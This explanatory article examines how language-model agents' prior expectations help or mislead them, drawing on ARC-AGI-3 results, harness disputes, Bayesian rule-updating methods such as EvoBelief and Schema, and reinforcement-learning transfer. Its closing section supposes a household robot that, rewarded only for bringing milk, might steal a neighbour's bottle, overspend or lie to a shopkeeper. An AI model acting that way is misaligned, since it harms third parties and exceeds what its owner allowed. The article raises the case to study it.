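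The games do rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which consists of very general expectations like those on Gunning's list from research on infants. Besides expecting objects to hold together, a player can assume that shapes may be symmetrical or lie inside one another, that things may fall or bounce, and that some of them pursue goals. A player therefore starts with a rough dynamics prior but almost no value prior. For example, the player can reasonably expect a blue square to stay where it is, but has no reason to expect that reaching it is worth anything.

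Each game starts with an easy level that serves as a tutorial, and later levels add rules and combine them with the old ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people could solve each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

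The games fall into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. Another 55 are semi-private: the foundation uses them to test models that run on their developers' servers, and accepts a small risk that the games leak. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules, so scores on the public and hidden sets aren't directly comparable.

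The score is called relative human action efficiency. For each level that an agent completes, it is

S = (h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first try. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions. Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions. An agent that also needs 10 scores 100% on the level, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A cap limits how much an agent can gain by beating the baseline. The official test also stops an agent after five times the human median, so the slowest agent that still completes a level scores about 4%.

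Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that matches people on the first level and then gets stuck earns 6.7% for that game, and one that gets stuck after three levels earns 40%.

### Mistaking one game for another

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private games with the foundation's standard harness. These scores are so low that the models must have done badly even on the tutorial levels.

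To find out why, the foundation's staff studied 160 runs on the public games. They wrote down a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the model's recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three kinds of failure but don't give counts. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official runs, so the evidence for how it reasoned comes from separate runs with a setup that made it explain its reasoning.

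In one kind of failure, the models repeatedly mistook a game for a well-known one, such as Breakout, Tetris, Sokoban, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were Breakout. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. GPT-5.5 treated this as a falling-sand simulation or as Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour.

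Such an analogy can mislead a model because a small visual resemblance leads it to assume the rest of a familiar game. A model that sees Breakout in a row of coloured blocks also assumes that a ball will bounce (a dynamics prior), that it can move a paddle (an affordance prior), and that the blocks are worth breaking (a value prior). All three may be wrong, in which case the model uses up its limited actions looking for a paddle that doesn't exist.

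In the most common failure, the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never concluded that it should turn the container first and then dip it to copy the pattern, and it scored 0% on the game. An analogy to a familiar game tends to fill this kind of gap, because the familiar game already has a goal.

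In the remaining kind of failure, a model completed a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match their shapes, but the model kept clicking on each target to "fill" it and never recovered. The false theory was probably harder to give up because it had seemed to work on the easy first level. Understanding the first level correctly did not always prevent errors on the second. In ar25, Opus 4.7 recognised within four steps that the pieces moved as mirror images. On the second level it discovered that the mirror line could move, but then began to invent rules about punching holes.

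The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to commit early to one theory and act on it, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but seldom settled on one. On ar25 it also noticed the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### How much the model can remember

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, again on the semi-private games with the standard harness. This surprised OpenAI, its developer, because the model had finished much longer commercial games such as *Pokémon FireRed*. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the score mainly to memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves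 and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

An agent in this position has to reinterpret the game on every turn, and it will tend to rely on its prior to do so. That may partly explain why GPT-5.5 kept returning to Tetris and Pong. It can't explain every failure, since Opus 4.7 kept its teleport theory from one level to the next, and better memory can also preserve a false theory.

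OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and the software summarised the history when it grew too long, instead of cutting it off. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. OpenAI also estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. That average is presumably so far below 100% because many testers were slower than the baseline or left games unfinished.

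The result started a dispute about what the test should measure. Five days earlier, Claude Opus 5 had set an official record of 30.2%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported OpenAI's figure as a reply to that record. The two scores aren't comparable, because the official record was set on hidden games and OpenAI used the easier public ones. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost twice as high on the public set as on the semi-private one.

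The foundation kept its harness simple because a harness can contain a lot of its designer's insight into particular games. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI that harnesses built for the benchmark remain off limits, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if the settings and the cost are reported.

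ARC Prize now reports separate results for two setups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September, gives the model's results under both setups on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

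| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning before each move made a large difference in the standard harness but almost none with the adapter. Perhaps it mattered in the standard harness because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to repeat it, though this doesn't explain why the low setting did worse than no reasoning at all. The runs at maximum effort cost about $17,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness.

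OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web objected to comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, still a very large improvement in less than two months.

ARC Prize published its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% in the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, at 81.2%. The table compares the main figures since the launch.

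| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.18% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and history summarised | Public | 38.3% |
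| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 100% |

More specialised harnesses can raise scores without changing the model. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the same public games where it had scored 13.3%. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. The higher score is somewhat generous, because games that scored below 80 got a second run at higher effort and the better result counted. Even so, the model could evidently learn most of these games with more support, although it had looked unable to in July.

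Many models still score far below the best. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Grok 4.7 at 10.05%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%, all released in September or later. Most of these are small versions of their developers' models. The list gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. The scores listed for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their scores with the adapter, so the gap between the best models and these four may be partly due to different harnesses.

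Two of the small models do well on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's older set of example-based puzzles. Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1%. The newer games provide no examples, so the player has to produce them by acting, remember them, and guess what counts as winning. These models can't yet do that reliably.

### Analogies in successful play

People use analogies as readily as language models do, although the May analysis makes analogies look like a weakness of the models. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked paid volunteers to think aloud while they played the public games. An on-screen message reminded players to keep talking after about ten seconds of silence. The researchers compared 144 completed games by 64 people with published runs by language models, including 119 completed games in three elaborate harnesses.

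People compared something in the game to something outside it in 37 of their 144 games (25.7%), and the models did so in 26 of 119 (21.8%). One person thought an object in the game BP35 was a pipe that would teleport them, as in *Super Mario Bros.*, but dropped the idea after seeing what happened. A model compared another game to peg solitaire, in which pieces jump over one another. A second model compared FT09 to Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one light also switches its neighbours.

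Both groups also worked out some rules before seeing them in action. Among the rules for which the researchers could date both the insight and the first demonstration, people did this for 4.0%, and the models in the three harnesses for between 7.3% and 11.3%, depending on the system. In one maze game, a player identified a green spot as the goal well before reaching it and headed for it. The designers had banned green as a sign for "go", but a spot that stands out at the end of a path still looks like a destination. Dubey and colleagues found that this expectation was the most useful one in their disguised games.

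Both people and models corrected most of their false beliefs. People stated 15 firm but wrong conclusions about the rules and corrected 11 of them (73%), while the models stated 593 and corrected 451 (76%). The models' total is probably much larger because they write down their assumptions as notes and code, while people leave many of theirs unspoken. These counts cover false beliefs of every kind, so they don't show how often a model dropped a wrong analogy.

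Neither study can establish whether making an analogy raises or lowers the chance of success. Liu and colleagues studied only completed games here, so their sample would exclude a player who took a game for Breakout and never recovered. The May analysis looked at two models that failed nearly every game. Together, the studies suggest that the harm comes from failing to test an analogy. The player who saw a Mario pipe treated the resemblance as a guess about one object, and one try was enough to refute it. GPT-5.5 used the Breakout analogy to decide which actions were worth trying, so it was less likely to find evidence against it.

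People and models did differ in how they looked for information. Of the actions people took to learn something, 40.6% explored something unfamiliar without any particular theory, compared with 10.7% for the models. The true difference may be smaller, because over a third of the models' actions served several purposes at once. People also described rules loosely more often, doing so at least once in half of their games, compared with 14.3% of the models' games. One person said that an enemy followed their path, and they planned to lead it on a detour without working out how far behind it was. A model recorded another enemy's route as five row numbers and a cycle of eight moves.

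GPT-6 Astra's notes were even more precise. In the standard harness, it developed a private shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for its position, what it was carrying and its direction. Using coordinates and quantities instead of everyday names may protect a model from misleading associations, because a pair of coordinates doesn't suggest a familiar game like Breakout.

### Better expectations or faster learning

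Memory accounts for part of the rise in scores, because changing it changes the score of the same model. But GPT-6 Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both used the standard harness, so the models improved too. Astra may have become better at discovering rules during play, or started with better expectations about games of this kind. Either would reduce the number of actions it needs, so the two explanations can't be distinguished from the score.

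Better expectations could come from training on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a model generates new tasks in the style of a test and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeated millions of times, this could cover the range of possible tasks so densely that the model has little left to learn during the test. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, whether on purpose or not. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta. The tests do use those colours for those digits, but the prompt contained only the digits.

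The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to prepare for, since they are deliberately different from the public ones. A model can't reach 99.9% on them by memorising solutions to the public games. But it could have practised on thousands of invented games that have the same grid and controls and also introduce one new rule per level. Only the details of a hidden game would then be unfamiliar.

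The think-aloud study provides weak evidence against this explanation for Astra. If Astra did well because it recognised the games, it should have anticipated more of their rules than earlier models did. In the standard harness, it recognised 9.3% of the rules before they first took effect, compared with 11.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 12.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, although Astra completed many more levels. But these figures depend on what each model wrote down, and the researchers warn that early recognition can have other causes, such as a clue in the opening picture.

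Astra's speed is harder to interpret. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI to need more exploration than people. It now says that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize also estimates how few actions each level would take someone who already knew the game. That estimate would be a more informative comparison for Astra than the human baseline, because an agent that came close to it on a first attempt must have explored very little.

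Competition entries run without internet access, so nobody can send the hidden games to a company's servers. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using an openly available model and a single graphics card. The agent tries short series of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the theories it has ruled out. The model is not trained on the test games, so it can learn about them only from these files and its recent history.

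This shows that a fairly modest model can learn many of the hidden games while playing. The model might not do as well in an environment its designers had not prepared for, since the whole system was built for this competition and one submitted version used weights trained further by reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices rather than to any single component.

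The games have no keys, letters or flowers, but like the puzzles in a book, they were made to be solved. Every level has a solution, the first is easy, later ones build on it, and most things on the screen are there for a reason. The same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize acknowledges that such closed, predictable games don't represent the complexity of the real world. A robot in a kitchen can't rely on these regularities. Its first task may be the hardest, and most of the objects it sees are irrelevant to making tea.

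Expectations of this kind are also a prior, and ARC-AGI-3 can't measure how much a model depends on them because all of its games satisfy them. Liu and colleagues propose that future tests include rules that contradict what players expect, along with hidden causes and delayed effects. A player would then need evidence from many actions to work out a rule, and early guesses based on familiar games would more often be wrong.

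## Correcting the prior with experience

Some expectations an agent takes from a language model will be wrong for its environment. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how quickly the agent should abandon them. Language-model agents often fall short of this standard unless the software around them records their predictions and compares them with what happens.

### How many failures it should take

Suppose an agent stands at a locked door with a key in its hand. It considers two rules, that the key opens the door and that a lever across the room does, and it favours the key by 99 to 1. The lock is stiff, so even the right key fails once in nine attempts. If the lever rule is true, the key always fails. A failed attempt is therefore nine times as likely under the lever rule. Bayes' rule for odds is

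new odds = old odds × P(observation | key rule) / P(observation | lever rule),

so each failure divides the odds for the key by nine.

| Failed attempts | Odds for the key, starting at 99 to 1 | Odds for the key, starting at 9,999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 to 1 | 1,111 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 123 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 7.4 | 13.7 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 to 66 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 to 596 | 1 to 5.9 |

Three failures reverse odds of 99 to 1, and odds a hundred times higher take only two more. One model in the car wash test favoured walking by about a million to one. If that score were a true degree of belief, seven such failures would overturn it.

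Experience cannot correct a prior of zero. If the agent gives the lever rule no probability, no number of failures will lead it to the lever, because zero times any ratio is zero. A language model seldom rules anything out explicitly, but omitting a possibility has the same effect, as when Codex never suggested the wood pickaxe.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the lock is jammed and not just stiff, even the right key will keep failing, so the second and third failures add almost no evidence. But in a game without chance events, a single failure under the right conditions is enough to rule out the key.

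Agents often change course too late or not at all. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that had to cool a mug in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. The agent tried to cool it at a worktop, across the kitchen from the fridge. It predicted that this would work, read "Nothing happens," and still hadn't recovered when it reached its limit of 50 decisions. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to turn on a red light bulb in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. The bulb wasn't in the room, but the agent kept acting as if it were there instead of searching elsewhere, and its score stagnated despite further training.

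In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to sort trained agents' failures into eight kinds. Confirmation bias, defined as overconfidence and failure to check conclusions, made up more than 10% of the errors in every setting. In the think-aloud study of ARC-AGI-3, however, models corrected about three quarters of their firm but false conclusions. Updating by Bayes' rule still requires a prediction made before the action and at least one rival rule for comparison, and an ordinary language-model agent may record neither.

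### World models that start from a language model's guess

Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, had a language model guess how an environment works and then used a few recordings to correct the guess. POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, a description of an environment whose full state the agent can't see. In their grid worlds, for example, the agent sees only a patch of three by three cells. It therefore keeps a belief Q, which gives a probability to each possible state, and updates it with Bayes' rule after every action a and observation o:

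Q′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · Q(s).

The sum predicts which state the environment may now be in, and the first factor gives more weight to states consistent with what the agent observes. The formula requires the transition function T and the observation probabilities, and the language model has to supply both.

Qwen 3.6 Plus received a description of the environment and, in the grid worlds, ten recorded episodes, and wrote a program to model the starting state, transitions, observations and rewards. The method ran this program alongside the recordings and scored how closely its predicted observations matched the real ones. Each prediction had a weight proportional to exp(−d/κ), where d is its distance from the real observation and κ sets the tolerance, so a near miss lowered a program's score without ruling it out. The language model received the score, the worst mismatches and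 the situations where its programs made different predictions, then revised the code. It continued revising during three episodes of play.

This search does not apply Bayes' rule exactly, but the programs that the language model tends to write act as the prior, and the score acts as the likelihood. Six and colleagues separated the two by also testing single proposals that the model never revised.

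| Environment | Task | Win rate, single proposal | Win rate, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | Pass through the only gap in a wall of lava | 8% | 83% |
| Four rooms | Find a goal in another room | 5% | 80% |
| Corners | Find the corner that contains the goal | 14% | 83% |
| Unlock | Fetch a key, open a door and reach the goal | 11% | 53% |
| Block | Stack six numbered blocks in order | 49% | 60% |

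For comparison, DreamerV3, which learns world models without a language model, started from the same recordings and played a thousand more episodes. It won 39% of the time on Lava but 87% on Unlock.

Not all of the improvement came from correcting wrong rules. On Four rooms, 40 of 49 single proposals already matched the environment's transitions, observations and rewards, yet agents using them hardly ever won. The comparison didn't cover the programs' assumptions about where the agent and the goal start, so the revisions may have improved those. On Lava, only 5 of 50 proposals matched, which makes it a better example of experience correcting a prior.

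In Block, a gripper moves along a row of three columns and stays where it is if the agent tries to push it past the last one. A program could instead assume that the gripper reappears at the other end. None of the 780 recorded steps included such a push, so the recordings were equally likely under both rules and left the odds between them unchanged. In eight of ten runs, the language model had the right rule before play began, presumably because its prior favoured that rule. The other two runs started with the wrong rule and kept it for all three episodes.

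Playing the game could have supplied the missing evidence, but revisions during play also introduced the wrong rule in three runs that had started with the right one, and only one of those runs recovered. Agents solved 95% of their episodes with the right rule and none with the wrong one. With the wrong rule, 38% of their actions changed nothing, which is evidence against that rule. But the agent isn't told whether its rule is right, so the method may have attributed the wasted moves to another cause.

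A wrong rule doesn't always reduce reward much. In half of the Lava runs, the final program treated lava as impassable, although stepping into it ends the episode. These runs earned nearly as much reward as the others (0.46 compared with 0.51) because entering lava is worthless under either rule. The wrong rule in Block caused failure because it made a useless move look like the best one.

The method also needs a good prior. When Six and colleagues used Qwen3 14B, a weaker model, the win rate on Lava was only 10%. Replacing meaningful names with uninformative labels lowered rewards in all the environments they tested.

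### Testing a rule before relying on it

In Block, nothing protected a correct rule from a bad revision. EvoBelief addresses this by attaching a record of evidence to every rule it learns. It leaves the language model unchanged and keeps a separate list of rules of the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y happens."

Before each action, the language model predicts the outcome. If the prediction is wrong, or if the next decision depends on something unknown, the system forms one or more hypotheses. The agent can't yet use a hypothesis to pursue its goal, but the hypothesis can justify an experiment. Before running the experiment, the system decides which results would support or refute the hypothesis.

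In most of the environments, a hypothesis becomes a rule only after support from at least two episodes and two different sets of objects. A success that the agent achieved by following the rule doesn't count as independent support. These conditions prevent the system from counting the same evidence twice. Three tries at the same jammed lock, for example, aren't three independent observations. After a counterexample, the system narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. It suspends the rule if too little evidence is left, and retires it if repeated counterexamples leave none.

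For the mug, EvoBelief had already formed a rule from cooling some bread and confirmed it with a lettuce. The rule was that the agent must be holding the object and standing at the open fridge to cool it. This changed the predicted outcome to "no effect", so the agent went to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 134 new ALFWorld tasks and compared it with a "frozen prior", the same agent without learned rules. In some runs, the prompt also included a memory of up to four similar moments from earlier episodes.

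| Model | Memory | Success with frozen prior | Success with EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 42.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 57.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 55.2% | 76.9% |

The smaller gains with memory suggest that remembered episodes and tested rules provide some of the same information. WorldEvolver, an earlier system that learns from failed predictions without this kind of validation, reached 72.4% with GPT-5.4 and memory, not significantly different from EvoBelief's result. Many of the rules were mundane, such as needing an empty hand to pick something up, but they were widely useful. More than 80% of rule-based decisions came in a different type of task from the one where the system had validated the rule.

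The rules of ALFWorld never change, and most of them fit a language model's priors. Wang and colleagues therefore also used MiniGrid, where the agent has 24 steps to unlock a door and lift a box in the next room. There are three keys, and the red one matches the door's color but never works. The blue one works for the first 20 episodes, then only the green one does, and the agent receives no notice of the change.

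| Variant | Frozen prior, before the change | Frozen prior, after | EvoBelief, before the change | EvoBelief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other surprises | 48% | 50% | 83% | 78% |
| The box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0% | 0% | 62% | 95% |
| The key only unlocks the door, which opens on a second, empty-handed try | 2% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

The two harder variants used layouts that the researchers had also used while building the system. On layouts they had set aside, EvoBelief succeeded in 69.6% of episodes and the frozen prior in 1.3%. After they swapped the names of colours and rooms, the figures were 80.8% and 7.1%, so the learned rules did not depend on those names.

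Simple Bayesian updating would have adapted slowly when the correct key changed, because it assumes that the true rule never changes. If each opened door multiplied the odds for the blue key by nine and each failure divided them by nine, it would take 20 failures to cancel 20 successes. EvoBelief can set aside the old evidence after counterexamples in two different episodes. In one run, the blue-key rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, and an experiment validated the green-key rule in episode 26.

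In MiniGrid, success fell to 0.4% without experiments. Waiting for independent confirmation made almost no difference. The system succeeded 69.6% of the time when it waited and 68.3% when it acted on the first supporting result. MiniGrid has no chance events, so one clear result is conclusive. Confirmation should matter more where a right action sometimes fails, as with the stiff lock.

Sometimes the prior can't supply the answer. In the game Reactor Lab, the agent has to discover a formula that links a crystal's measured property to a reactor's frequency. EvoBelief completed 10 of 12 normal versions and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the three other systems completed none. When the researchers gave EvoBelief a formula learned in other versions and did not let it experiment, it identified the right property but had the wrong numbers, and it failed all ten attempts. In all these environments,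 EvoBelief relied on code its designers wrote to turn observations into possible conditions and effects.

### Writing the rules as a program

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model define what the rules can be about. The model writes its whole description of the environment as a program, as in the specialised ARC-AGI-3 harness described earlier.

The program predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The harness runs the program on every step recorded so far, reports each mismatch, and passes it only if there are none. This is stricter than the scoring in Lava and Block, where a near miss still earned some credit. The model can then use the harness to search within the program for actions that reach a goal or test an open question, without using any moves in the game. As the agent carries out a plan, the harness compares each result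 with the prediction and cancels the remaining actions at the first mismatch.

Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% on the public games in Claude Code, a general harness that already let it keep notes and run programs, and 99.2% with Schema. Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which mattered, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions.

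| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No check against the history | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4% |

Removing the mid-plan check did the most harm. Without it, 58% of the agent's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had already failed. In one level, the agent assumed that it could refuel twice at the same station. Evidence against this was available, but the agent continued its plan for 42 actions after the first mismatch, went back to the used station and ran out of energy.

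The check against the history guards against revisions like those that spoiled the Block programs. In a game about mirrors, an agent without this check revised its program to predict the current level better, and the program's agreement with the whole history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. The full system's final program for that game reproduced 99.6% of the history.

Writing and testing a program takes effort at first but can save effort later. On DiG-bench, the set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra spent more on the early levels with Schema than with the basic harness, and less on levels 9 to 14. Its average cost over all completed levels was $3.40 with Schema and $4.00 without it. The program also preserves what the agent has learned. In MazeBench, a game with 256 connected rooms, the agent discovered that it keeps sliding on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later,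 it used the rule again to plan a 38-step route, although the harness had condensed the agent's history at least 20 times since.

### Training the correction into the weights

A developer can also train the language model itself in the environment with reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues studied whether this training also helps in other environments. They trained two small models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. The table shows the larger model's scores out of 100.

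| Training environment | Score there before training | Score there after training | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

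The larger model gained about 41 points on average in environments where it had trained and 3.4 points in others. The smaller model gained about 51 and 3.3 points. Training transferred well within one environment. Practising only the easier shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5, so it must have learned how the shop works, not just how to do particular tasks.

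Transfer between environments seems to depend on shared skills and formats. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both involve searching for key details. Training on BabyAI instead lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the agent having come to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step and WebShop doesn't. This can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training.

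Training in a second environment did little damage to what the model had learned in the first. For example, the larger model scored 86.3 on WebShop after training on WebShop and then TextCraft, almost the same as before the TextCraft training. But training on BabyAI was still harmful, and reduced the WebShop score of a model already trained on TextCraft from 38.3 to 23.0. These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly corrects a model's expectations about the environment it trains in, though larger models might transfer more.

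### Where to keep a correction

The simplest way to correct a prior is to add what the agent has learned to its prompt. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 explore websites before it received any tasks. It acted as ten invented users per site and noted what each action did, for example that a button opens a calendar. Another model removed trivial and repeated notes, and the rest went into the prompt for every later task. On 48 tasks that each involved several sites, success rose from 2% to 23%. Each site has to be explored only once, however many tasks follow. But a note could enter the prompt after a single observation, and the filter was not designed to remove false notes.

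An agent can keep notes in an external memory and retrieve them in later episodes. In ScienceWorld, where scores run from −100 to 100, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters averaged −61.3 without further training. Reflexion, which stores the model's reviews of its earlier attempts, raised the average to 17.1 without changing the weights, and ordinary reinforcement learning reached 33.2.

Liu and colleagues combined the two in a method called EMPO². During some attempts, the model receives tips that it wrote after earlier ones. Part of the training then removes the tips and makes the actions from better-than-average attempts more likely without them. The trained model averaged 75.9 without memory. In preliminary tests on new types of task, giving it a memory again let it improve within ten steps without further training.

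| Where the correction is kept | Main cost | How long it lasts | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Extra text for the model to read at every step | Until the harness removes or shortens it | It can mislead every decision, but deleting it solves the problem |
| Notes in external memory | Writing, storing and finding the notes | Across tasks, until someone edits them | It can return in situations where it doesn't apply |
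| Tested rules or a program | Experiments and checks | Across tasks, until a counterexample | A failed prediction can expose it, if the agent encounters one |
| Weights | Training over many attempts | Until further training changes it | It is hard to find or remove, and can affect other environments |

A correction in the prompt is easy to lose. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose sharply once the harness preserved the model's earlier reasoning. Losing a correction is sometimes an advantage, though. Chen and colleagues also tried adding a small vector to the model's final layer and adjusting it at each step to fit the wording of the current environment. They reset the vector to zero after every episode so that a bad adjustment could not affect the next task.

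A lasting correction needs stronger evidence, because a mistake in it will affect more decisions. In the simulated home, for example, checking DeepSeek's reports against the objects' actual positions would have kept the false ones out of the robot's memory. A developer could therefore keep a new rule in the prompt or a separate list until it has passed independent tests, and train it into the weights only if it is useful in many environments.

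All of these methods also need evidence, so the agent often has to make the mistake at least once, which is acceptable if the mistake is trying a locked door but not if it is touching a live wire. EvoBelief was tested only in text environments. Wang and colleagues suggest explicit risk limits or human approval for experiments with serious or irreversible effects.

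## Common sense about acceptable conduct

An agent shouldn't have to learn about theft by stealing, just as it can't safely learn about live wires by touching them. So far, the value prior has mostly concerned which states and actions help an agent reach its goal. In everyday speech, "good" also describes how someone behaves while pursuing a goal, including whether they avoid things a decent person wouldn't do, even when nobody has forbidden them. This sense of "good" as approval misled models in the car wash question, but it matters here in its own right.

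Suppose someone sends a household robot out for a pint of milk. The corner shop has run out, but there is a full bottle on the neighbour's doorstep. Taking it would be the quickest way to carry out the instruction, and a reward of 1 for milk and 0 for anything else would favour it. The owner didn't tell the robot not to take the neighbour's milk, because it didn't occur to them that they had to. They also didn't tell it not to spend £30 on a taxi to the supermarket, or not to lie to a shopkeeper that the milk is for a sick child. Most importantly, they didn't tell it that it could come home without milk and say so.

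These expectations only work if the robot also understands the situation correctly. If the neighbour had put the bottle out for the robot to collect, taking it would be fine. A robot that steals the neighbour's milk may have ignored who owned it, or it may have been wrong about who did.

### A conscience for text adventures

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika et al., 2021) tested whether a language model's moral judgements could restrain a game-playing agent. The study used 25 text adventures from Infocom, a 1980s games company. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every point where the player could do something morally significant. Each mark records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale of 1 to 3. Murder counts as 3, theft as 2 and attempted theft as 1. An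 act is marked bad if it is bad in some respect, even if something else might justify it.

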